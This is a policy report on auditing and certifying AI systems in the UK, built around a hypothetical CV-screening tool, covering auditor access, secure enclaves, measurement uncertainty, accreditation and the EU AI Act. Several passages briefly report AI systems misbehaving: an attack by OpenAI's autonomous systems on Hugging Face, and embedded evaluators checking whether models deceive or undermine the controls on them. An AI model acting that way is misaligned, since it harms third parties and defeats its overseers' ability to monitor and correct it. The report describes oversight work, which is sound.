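Assessors need more than full access to a model. A modern language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can identify a bias just by reading them. Assessors also cannot tell from the parameters how people use the model's output, for example that recruiters reject every applicant who scores below 60 without opening the CV.

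When assessors see a system also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise earlier. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo also pointed out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wanted to work inside AI companies as an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the paper's conclusion. The argument about timing is stronger for AI agents that a developer uses internally than for a CV-screening tool, which does little until an employer buys it.

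METR later examined Anthropic's claims with much deeper access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR was judging newer models than in its earlier review, so the change in its verdict may not be due to better access.

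### Three audits of the CV-screening tool

The table suggests what access three services might need, and what each could cost the developer:

| Service | Access it needs | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Permission to run many test CVs, plus real scores matched with applicants' sex, ethnicity, age and disability. Training data if the auditor has to find the cause of a difference | A rival that obtained enough CVs and scores could build an imitation. Applicants' personal data could leak |
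| Security test | Permission to attack a copy of the tool and its connections to other systems. Source code makes the search faster | The report is a list of ways to break in. A careless test could disrupt customers' hiring |
| Governance audit | Policies, contracts, complaints, records of updates, and interviews with staff. Rarely the model itself | The papers may show that managers knew about a fault, which could help someone suing the company |

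A developer could reduce these risks by granting access in stages. The bias auditor would start with test CVs and receive training data only if the scores differed between groups. This protects the developer's secrets when the tool passes, but a developer could stall by approving the test CVs and then spending months considering the request for training data. The two sides should therefore agree in advance what result would entitle the auditor to see more.

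### When the seller cannot open the model either

Many developers of CV-screening tools use another company's language model instead of training their own. They write instructions for the model, send it each CV over the internet, and turn its reply into a score. The model's owner keeps the parameters and training data to itself, so neither the developer nor the employer that buys the tool can inspect them.

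An auditor can still run test CVs through the complete tool and read the developer's instructions to the model. If the tool penalises career gaps, the auditor could repeat the test with a different company's model and the same instructions. If the penalty disappears, it probably came from the original model. A penalty that remains may come from the instructions, or from a similar bias that both models learned from similar text.

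Testing the model alone would not be enough, because an evaluator may miss the effect of the software around it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, gave this warning about AI agents. In the CV case, a model that treats applicants fairly could still produce unfair scores if the developer instructed it to favour people who had never taken a break from work.

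Another problem is that the model's owner may change or withdraw it. The developer can ask for a fixed version and a warning before any change, but a small software firm has little bargaining power with a company like OpenAI. The firm could instead use a model with openly available parameters, which an auditor can download and examine, though the training data often remain secret.

In a self-assessment questionnaire, the UK government asks firms whether they request and receive documentation from the suppliers of their AI systems. A firm could answer "yes, always" and still have no information about the training data, because its supplier never had any. The consortium could address this by asking each firm in the supply chain to pass on what it knows and to state what its own supplier refused to provide.

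### Letting assessors in without giving secrets away

The UK government suggests three remedies in its roadmap: secure technical environments, standards for transparency, and guidelines for sharing information. As an example of a secure environment, it cites a pilot by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They tried using secure enclaves to evaluate AI. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read.

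Enclaves suit evaluations in which both sides have secrets. The developer wants to protect its model. The evaluator may want to protect its test questions, since a developer that saw them could train the model to give the right answers. An evaluation in an enclave typically works like this:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on which results may come out.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed digital fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
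3. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both in encrypted form. Each side releases its key only to an enclave that has passed the check.
4. The program decrypts the model and the questions inside the enclave and runs the test.
5. The agreed results, such as an overall score, leave the enclave. The model and the questions do not.

The same method could let an auditor combine the CV-screening tool with an employer's records of applicants' ethnicity and disability. The auditor would receive the shortlisting rate for each group without seeing the model or any individual's file.

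However, the auditor gets only the results the program was written to produce. If they look odd, following up may require a new program and a new agreement. The developer could also load a different model from the one it sells, unless someone compares the two. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, so developers may still hesitate to use them. Enclaves also don't help governance auditors who need to interview staff, such as the head of engineering. The government describes the pilot in one sentence of the roadmap and reports no results, so the pilot provides little evidence that the method would suit ordinary commercial audits.

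The government's example of a transparency standard is IEEE 7001, published in 2021. The government states that the standard "requires that all government-funded AI systems adhere to appropriate transparency standards". This appears to be a mistake, because IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law, a contract or the supplier's own promise makes it binding.

The standard sets out checkable levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, separately for groups such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A user of the CV-screening tool might need only a plain explanation of what the score means, while someone investigating a discrimination complaint would need records of individual decisions. An employer could write the level it wants into the purchase contract. The consortium could use the same structure to define a level of access for each type of audit.

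Guidelines are the easiest remedy to introduce. The government thinks that state-backed guidelines could give firms and assessors shared expectations. Their most valuable advice would probably be that an employer should ask for audit rights before it signs the contract for the CV-screening tool, while the developer still wants the sale. They could also tell firms to keep a record of each AI system, as the government's questionnaire encourages, so that the records are ready for an auditor. But a developer that prefers secrecy can ignore voluntary guidelines, and a large one may lose few customers by doing so.

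### What AI laboratories agreed to show in late 2026

Companies that build the most advanced models have recently negotiated access in much more detail. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by bringing independent evaluators inside the companies.

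Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would see the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes.

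OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

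| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the assessor may see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, selected tests, and records of earlier runs |
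| What the company may hold back | Sensitive information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affected its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

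METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

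Other critics agreed. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

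Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom, and the company cannot veto its findings. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to move faster. METR also described Anthropic's right to redact more broadly than EconoTimes had, as covering "any non-public information".

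In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the August report under older and quite different terms. The METR researchers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. An assessor who has seen little has few secrets to reveal, so the firm can let them publish everything. Deeper access is likely to produce better conclusions, but readers may have to accept more of them on trust.

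The consortium faces the same trade-off with much smaller budgets. Nobody will place six people in an office for four months to check one CV-screening tool, but several of the laboratories' terms would cost almost nothing to copy. An auditor's contract could forbid the developer from removing a finding because it is unfavourable, and it could guarantee the auditor's right to report any refusal of access. An employer might then read, "We asked for the training data and the developer declined, so we cannot explain why applicants with career gaps score lower." Instead of writing its own standard, the consortium could adapt AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that Transluce plans to use to document its working conditions.

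Interviews would also be cheap. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots, and an engineer at the CV-screening firm might mention the bias test whose results somebody deleted. The terms would have to protect that engineer. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This prevents an assessor from publishing unverified claims as fact. But if the firm also chose which employees the auditor could meet, it could leave out the engineer who remembers the test.

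## Measuring AI systems reliably

Two honest auditors with full access to the CV-screening tool could each run 400 test applications and still report different error rates, such as 5% and 7%. The employer needs to know whether the gap comes from an auditor's mistake, different definitions of an error, or chance, and whether either figure applies to its own applicants. techUK said in September 2026 that without common benchmarks and metrics, buyers will find it hard to verify assurance claims or compare providers.

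Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with problems like these. NPL, which has a seat on the consortium, maintains Britain's primary measurement standards and has begun to apply the same ideas to AI.

### What makes a measurement good

A measurement is repeatable if the same person, using the same method under the same conditions, gets nearly the same result again. It is reproducible if somebody else can get that result too. Neither property makes a measurement correct. For example, bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high give repeatable but wrong results.

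Metrologists guard against that kind of error with traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons that ends at an accepted reference. A grocer can check the shop's scales against test weights, which a laboratory has compared with more accurate weights, and so on back to a national standard. Each comparison adds a known amount of uncertainty.

There is no national standard for a correct hiring decision. To count the tool's errors, an auditor needs another source of right answers, perhaps a panel of experienced recruiters who read the same applications. The closest thing to traceability is then a record of who the recruiters were, what instructions they followed and how often they disagreed. With that record and the same applications, a second auditor could repeat the test.

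The auditors also have to agree on what they are measuring. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement methods and scales people choose. Suppose 100 of the 400 test applicants are strong candidates, and the tool rejects 14 of them and passes 6 weak ones. An auditor who counts every mistake will report an error rate of 5% (20 of 400), while one who measures how often the tool rejects strong candidates will report 14%. Both figures are correct, but an employer comparing the reports would think the auditors had tested different products.

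A measurement is incomplete without its uncertainty. The AI Standards Hub, which NPL helped to found, illustrates this with a weather app that gives a percentage chance of rain. The percentage is more useful than a bare prediction because it helps people decide whether to take an umbrella.

NPL's Paul Duncan wrote in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that metrology helps ensure that AI systems do not perpetuate bias, although someone still has to fix any bias that good measurement reveals.

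### How sure is a 5% error rate?

The tool misjudged 20 of 400 applications, or 5%, but a different 400 would probably have produced a slightly different count. The standard error is an estimate of the size of this variation, and here it is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from roughly 3% to 7%. If auditors repeated the test many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true error rate.

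The two auditors who reported 5% and 7% had 400 applications each. With samples of that size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about three percentage points, so the employer has no reason to think that either auditor made a mistake. Such a gap between two tools would also be no reason to prefer one over the other.

More test cases narrow the interval, but slowly. Because the number of cases is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many:

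| Test applications | Errors, if the rate stays at 5% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 3.9% to 6.1% |
| 6,400 | 320 | 4.5% to 5.5% |

The auditor would therefore need 1,200 more applications to halve the interval. If a recruiter takes five minutes to judge each one, the total reading time rises from about 33 hours to 133. For a cheap tool that only sorts applications for a person to read, the extra precision may not be worth the money.

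The interval also accounts only for chance differences between samples. Suppose the recruiters misjudged 8 of the 400 applications. The true number of errors could then be anywhere from 12 to 28, or 3% to 7%, a range as wide as the confidence interval. Reading more applications would not reduce this uncertainty if the recruiters kept making mistakes at the same rate.

### Why the result may not hold for another employer

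Crick noted that organisations may use the same system with different data, workflows and amounts of human oversight. A difference in applicants alone can make a test result misleading.

Suppose 360 of the 400 test applicants had worked without a break and 40 had a career gap, and the tool misjudged 12 of the first group (3.3%) and 8 of the second (20%). Another employer, running a scheme for parents returning to work in which half the applicants have a career gap, should expect an error rate of nearly 12%, far outside the interval of 3% to 7%. Testing 1,600 applicants with the original mix would only have made the auditor more confident in an error rate that doesn't apply to this employer.

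If the auditor reports each group separately, the second employer can calculate the 12% itself. But the 20% comes from only 40 people, and a method suited to small samples gives a range of about 10% to 35% for the true rate among applicants with gaps. The employer's overall error rate could therefore be between about 7% and 19%. The calculation also assumes that the employer's applicants with gaps resemble those in the test. A trial on a few hundred of the employer's own past applications would be a better guide.

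NPL held a scientific meeting on these problems in October 2025, which Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026) summarised in *Getting the Measure of AI*. NPL's Stacie Hoffmann says there that one of the five principles from the meeting was to measure a system's effects in the real world and not just the model. For the CV-screening tool, that might mean checking whether the people it shortlists turn out to be good at the job. But the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. It could interview a small random sample of them anyway, though few employers will want to spend the time.

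### Why one test is not enough

Emma McGuigan, who chairs the consortium, argued for continuous assurance in an interview with Martin Cooper, BCS's editor-in-chief. She said developers could test traditional software against defined requirements because it followed rules. AI works from statistical patterns, so a small change in the input can have unpredictable effects and there is "no finite test suite". Models also get worse as the data they receive drift from the data they learned from. Cooper asked whether continuous assurance should replace certification on day one. McGuigan replied that AI needs continuous checks, and that its creators should not be "marking their own homework".

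She also said that AI systems keep learning from new data once they are in use. Some do, but many commercial models stay the same until the developer updates them. The case for continuous assurance doesn't depend on this point, because a tool's results can get worse even if nobody changes it.

Suppose an auditor tests the CV-screening tool in March and certifies it for one year. By June, most applicants are using AI to rewrite their CVs, and nearly every CV contains the phrases that the tool scores highly. The tool has not changed, but its scores no longer separate strong applicants from weak ones. An employer who relies on the certificate in July will be misled, even though it still correctly records the March test.

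A certificate could end early after a specified change, such as a new version of the tool, its use for a different kind of job, or a new minimum score for an interview. This would deal with changes that the developer or employer makes and knows about, but somebody has to keep measuring to catch a change in the applicants.

For example, recruiters could judge 100 randomly chosen applications each month without seeing the tool's scores, and investigate if they disagree with the tool on 10 or more. If the tool's true error rate were 5%, they would get a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate doubled to 10%, they would have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and about a 91% chance within three months. The tool could unfairly reject many applicants in that time, but under the six-monthly audits in the government's recruitment example, the problem could last twice as long.

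Continuous assurance has its own difficulties. A small employer may not get 100 applications a month. If the developer does the monitoring, it is again checking its own work. An outside auditor who stays for years may grow too close to the client, a risk known in accountants' codes as the familiarity threat.

McGuigan wants assurance to cover people, data and "engines" (the AI models), and thinks the engines should be accredited too. This goes well beyond the consortium's job, which is mainly about people.

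Officials have already adopted continuous assurance as guidance for the public sector. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post by the Central Digital and Data Office, introduces a testing framework that runs from planning and data preparation to monitoring after launch. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, separates evaluating the model from testing the whole system, including its data flows and user interface. An employer could use the same distinction, since a change to the recruiters' screen might lead recruiters to stop reading low-scoring CVs even though the model had not changed.

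### The Centre for AI Measurement

The government is paying NPL to develop better ways to measure AI systems. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), describes a programme worth £10.5 million before VAT, running from April 2026 to March 2030. The Centre is to research how to evaluate AI (especially highly capable systems), help companies develop and check new assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative to NPL.

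The targets in the notice are modest relative to the funding. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet both of these without producing a method that any auditor uses.

NPL's plans are more ambitious. Its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, promises more "robust, repeatable and comparable" ways to assess AI, including methods for quantifying uncertainty. It lists two talks on measurement protocols. A protocol that specified how to choose the test applications and what counts as an error would remove much of the disagreement between the two auditors. The government's keynote speaker was to be an official from BIST, which is further evidence that BIST has taken over DSIT's work on AI assurance. The programme lists Dame Wendy Hall, one of the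 consortium's two independent experts, as NPL's strategic adviser on AI.

### Where is the Innovation Fund?

The Centre is closely connected with the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, the £11 million that the government promised in the roadmap for new ways of checking highly capable AI. The money was to start flowing in 2026, but the first round seems to have slipped:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
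| 3 September 2025 | The government promises that the fund's first round will open in spring 2026 |
| 21 January 2026 | DSIT signs the contract for the Centre |
| 29 January 2026 | The government and NPL announce the Centre |
| 28 July 2026 | The OECD, an intergovernmental body, updates its entry on the fund and still describes the spending in the future tense |
| Early September 2026 | NPL opens a call for evidence on testing AI |
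| 28 September 2026 | techUK schedules a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications" |
| 9 October 2026 | NPL's call for evidence closes |

If techUK's description was accurate, the first round was at least three months late. DSIT's abolition in July may have added to the delay but cannot have caused it, because spring was already over. As of early December, neither an open round nor a list of winners appears to be public.

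It is also unclear how much money is left. NPL called the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, so the £10.5 million may come out of the £11 million, which would leave only £500,000. DSIT spent about that much on its earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, in which four teams developed ways to audit AI for bias. But *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament in March, lists the fund and the Centre as separate measures, and *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (OECD, 2026) describes the whole £11 million as support for research, pilot projects and prototypes. NPL may also pass some of its own budget on to companies, since its launch programme mentions "future funding and support opportunities".

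NPL issued a call for evidence to find out which testing problems the Centre should tackle first. It invited assurance firms, developers, buyers, researchers, regulators and standards bodies to describe what they could not test, what stood in the way and where public support would help. The questions concentrated on methods, tools and testing facilities rather than governance. NPL does not appear to have published results yet. The responses probably overrepresent firms hoping for grants, which had a good reason to reply, and underrepresent employers who have never heard of a bias audit.

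Much of the Centre's work will come too late for the consortium's first outputs in June 2027. But the consortium could improve how auditors report their results without new science. It could require them to state, next to every error rate, how many cases they tested, how wide the confidence interval is, who decided the right answers and which groups of people the test covered.

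## Standards, accreditation and recognition abroad

A British credential helps exporters only if foreign buyers and regulators accept the work of the people who hold it. Suppose a registered British auditor tests the CV-screening tool for bias, and the developer then offers it to a German employer that has never heard of the register. If the employer asks for a second audit from a German firm it knows, the developer pays twice for much the same tests and may hire the German firm from the start next time.

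BCS has asked one of the consortium's working groups to examine the data standards that AI assurance relies on, and to consider how well Britain's approach fits with approaches elsewhere, including in the EU and the United States. The group is to draw on BCS's work with the skills framework SFIA and the engineering body IEEE. By June 2027 it should recommend which data standards to adopt and how to make the consortium's skills framework and professional standards usable abroad.

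SFIA could help, because employers in many countries use it. A German employer could look up what a level 5 auditor does, but would still have to trust whoever in Britain decided that the auditor had reached that level.

A buyer who trusts an auditor may still be unable to use the report abroad. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year from an independent auditor. The city requires no particular credential, so British auditors can already do this work, whether or not they are registered. But the rules specify the calculation, which compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a British report that covered only age and disability would not meet the requirement.

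Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, warned that without common standards, organisations face "a patchwork of incompatible national frameworks". He wants countries to recognise one another's AI certifications so that firms do not have to repeat assessments. Much of the system needed for this already exists for some kinds of certificate.

### The chain behind a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published it in December 2023. If the developer of the CV-screening tool wants a certificate that buyers abroad will trust, the chain works like this:

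1. The developer organises its management of AI to meet ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A certification body, which is usually a private company, audits the developer and issues the certificate.
3. The certification body has to meet two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for audits of AI management.
4. UKAS checks the certification body against those requirements, partly by watching its auditors at work, and accredits it if they are good enough.
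5. Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to accept one another's accreditations.

The last step allows a certificate to be accepted abroad. A German employer may know neither the British certification body nor UKAS, but it probably knows the German accreditation body, which recognises UKAS. Two international associations, ILAC and IAF, used to run these arrangements. According to the AIQI Consortium, the two were to merge into the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which was due to launch in January 2026.

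ISO/IEC 42006, the newest part of the chain, was released on 7 July 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). Until then, certification bodies had only the general standard to help them decide how much an auditor needed to know about AI. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) explains that the new standard covers skills, independence, confidentiality and the audit process, and should make it easier for countries to recognise one another's certificates.

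Recognition may work less smoothly in practice. BSI holds accreditation for this work from both UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body, and *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* mentions a third accreditation, from the American body ANAB. BSI would have little reason to pay for three if buyers everywhere accepted any one of them. Timing may be part of the explanation, because UKAS did not accredit anyone for the standard until November 2025.

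### What the certificate proves

A 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management of AI, within a stated scope. For example, LRQA (2025) certified the management system of ANS Group, a Manchester company, with a scope that includes its use of other companies' AI. Buyers have to read the scope, because a certificate for how a company uses AI gives them little information about any AI it builds and sells. LRQA also accepts no liability to people who rely on the certificate without a contract with LRQA.

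If the developer of the CV-screening tool had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering it, an employer would know that outside auditors had looked at how the developer assigns responsibility, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects mistakes, but would not know whether the tool was fair. For example, the developer's rules might require a bias test before each release. If the test showed that the tool shortlists disabled applicants far less often than others, a manager could record the risk, accept it and release the tool anyway. A certification auditor might question that decision, but the developer would have followed its process, and the standard sets no limit on the gap in shortlisting rates.

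The certificate is still useful to the employer because a certified developer is more likely to have kept the test results and update records that a bias auditor will need. Certificates normally last three years, with a follow-up audit at least once a year that should reveal whether the developer has stopped following its own rules.

Esther Mallowah told ICAEW that people sometimes assume ISO/IEC 42006 applies to every kind of AI audit, when it covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The same mistake is easy to make about accreditation. A firm that UKAS has accredited to certify AI management systems may do that well without knowing how to run a bias test.

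### How far UKAS has got

UKAS first asked certification bodies to express interest by 31 March 2024. Eight applied for the first phase of the pilot, according to UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update*. By September 2025 UKAS had named seven that were close to finishing and had 12 more in a second group. Its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it had become the first to gain accreditation. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, as Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports, and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS publishes a schedule of what each accredited body may certify. TUV UK's schedule included AI management systems by June 2026, as does UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for NQA, dated 30 October. The NQA schedule also allows it to issue certificates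 in any country.

That makes at least five accredited bodies, all from the first seven. There may be more, because UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot has finished and applications remain open, but gives no total.

So accreditation has produced results sooner than professionalisation, although the government thought accreditation was less ready. This comparison slightly overstates accreditation's progress. These five firms can certify that a developer manages its AI properly, but the government's doubts were about accrediting firms for the full range of AI assurance, and UKAS has not solved that problem.

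The consortium faced a more direct challenge in August 2026, when PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). The accreditation uses ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. A year earlier, the government had found no accredited body awarding such certificates. PECB's auditor certificate covers only governance, so it would not show that someone could measure bias in the CV-screening tool. But an employer abroad can already check the chain of accreditation behind it, while the consortium's credential does not exist yet.

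This should influence the consortium's choice between certification and registration. A certificate for AI auditors could follow the same route as PECB's, with UKAS checking the organisation that awards it and foreign accreditation bodies recognising UKAS. A professional register usually sits outside that system, so whoever runs it would probably have to negotiate recognition abroad with professional bodies country by country, and many countries have no professional body for AI assessors.

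### What an assessor can test against

None of these standards explains how to measure the CV-screening tool's bias. The best-known document on measuring bias is ISO/IEC 24027, published in 2021, which describes where bias comes from and several ways to measure it. One measure, demographic parity, compares how often the tool shortlists each group. Another, equality of opportunity, makes the same comparison among strong candidates only.

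Equality of opportunity and demographic parity can give different results for the same hiring tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are strong candidates. The tool shortlists 80% of the strong candidates in each group and nobody else, so it picks 40 men and 24 women. It treats the groups identically by equality of opportunity, which compares only strong candidates, but there is a large gap by demographic parity, because it shortlists 40% of all the men and 24% of all the women. ISO/IEC 24027 does not specify which measure is right for hiring or how big a gap is acceptable.

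The UK government suggested basing a certificate on ISO/IEC 24027, but this would be difficult with the document as published. It is a technical report, a type of ISO publication that gives information and sets no requirements. An auditor can use its methods but would need pass-or-fail criteria from elsewhere.

ISO and IEC have published the 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Its measures include completeness and representativeness. An auditor could use them to show, for instance, that a tool trained on applications for graduate office jobs had almost no CVs from warehouse managers in its training data. As with bias, somebody still has to decide how complete and representative the data must be for the job in question. The consortium's working group could help, even without writing new standards, by recommending which measures British auditors should report so that clients can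 compare their results.

BSI sells an algorithm auditing service that uses a set of such documents to keep its methods consistent from one client to the next. In October 2026 it added three schemes, covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These come much closer than a 42001 certificate to what the employer wants to know. But consistency within BSI doesn't guarantee that a rival firm would get the same result.

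### How the EU assesses high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act applies to a British developer if it sells its system in the EU or if people there use the system's output, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider then attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

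For some systems, the assessment needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for the purpose. Which ones depends on the type of system:

| Type of system | Who performs the assessment | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other listed high-risk uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, or a notified body if the relevant European standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | 2 December 2027 |
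| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union (2024) therefore lets the developer of the CV-screening tool assess itself. Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a guide from a software vendor, lists the steps for a recruitment tool. The developer writes the technical documentation, sets up systems for managing risk and quality, records its assessment, signs a declaration, enters the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to test the tool for bias, although regulators can investigate it later. If the tool changes in a way the original assessment did not plan for, it may need a new assessment.

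The EU AI Act's rules for recruitment tools were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. It attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the change took effect on 27 July and did not change other duties, including the bans on certain uses of AI.

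The missing standards matter because when a provider follows an official European standard, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. A 42001 certificate does not bring this legal presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one official standard, on quality management for AI providers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were largely cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

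The delay also makes the working group's task harder. The group has to recommend by June 2027, six months before the main rules apply, how British practice should fit with Europe's. Most of the European standards may still be drafts then.

### Can a British assessor's work count?

A British firm cannot normally act as a notified body under the EU AI Act, even with UKAS accreditation, because the Act requires notified bodies to be established in an EU country. The EU can make exceptions for countries with which it has an agreement on conformity assessment, but its 2020 trade deal with Britain does not include one, and no later agreement covering AI appears to exist.

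A large UK firm can act as an EU notified body through a company based in the EU, but a specialist with a dozen employees would find it hard to justify an office there. BSI already does this for medical devices through a Dutch company, and reported in November 2025 that it was under evaluation for the same role under the AI Act.

None of this matters much for the CV-screening tool, because its developer does not need a notified body. The developer can hire a British auditor to test for bias and put the results in its technical documentation. It remains responsible for the assessment, and a German regulator can disagree with the auditor. But the auditor's report may persuade the German employer to buy the tool if the employer has some reason to trust the auditor. Providing that reason is probably the best chance a British credential has of being useful in Europe. The credential may also help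 assessors get jobs at notified bodies, which must show that their staff are competent.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations already using generative AI with assurance providers who tested their systems. The UK government cited the pilot in its roadmap as an example of other countries investing in new assurance methods.

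The foundation published its findings that May. It had matched 17 organisations, in fields including healthcare and finance, with 16 testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, such as chatbots and tools for summarising documents, for problems that mattered to the organisation using each one.

The work produced four lessons. Testers had to decide with each client which risks mattered in its setting, because general tests of the underlying model missed many of them. Almost nobody had suitable test data ready, so people had to create it, often with help from AI. Checking only the final output was sometimes not enough, and testers learned more from the steps in between. Language models could help mark the results, but people had to check that the models marked as an expert would.

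All four would apply to the CV-screening tool if it used a language model. The third is also a reason to give assessors more than black-box access, since an auditor who can see how the tool summarises a CV before scoring it may find that the summary leaves out part-time jobs.

The pilot was small, and its participants were volunteers, who probably had less to hide than most. It did not compare different testers on the same application, so it cannot show whether two firms would have reached the same findings. It also created no credential, so a tester who did well has only the foundation's report to show a client abroad.

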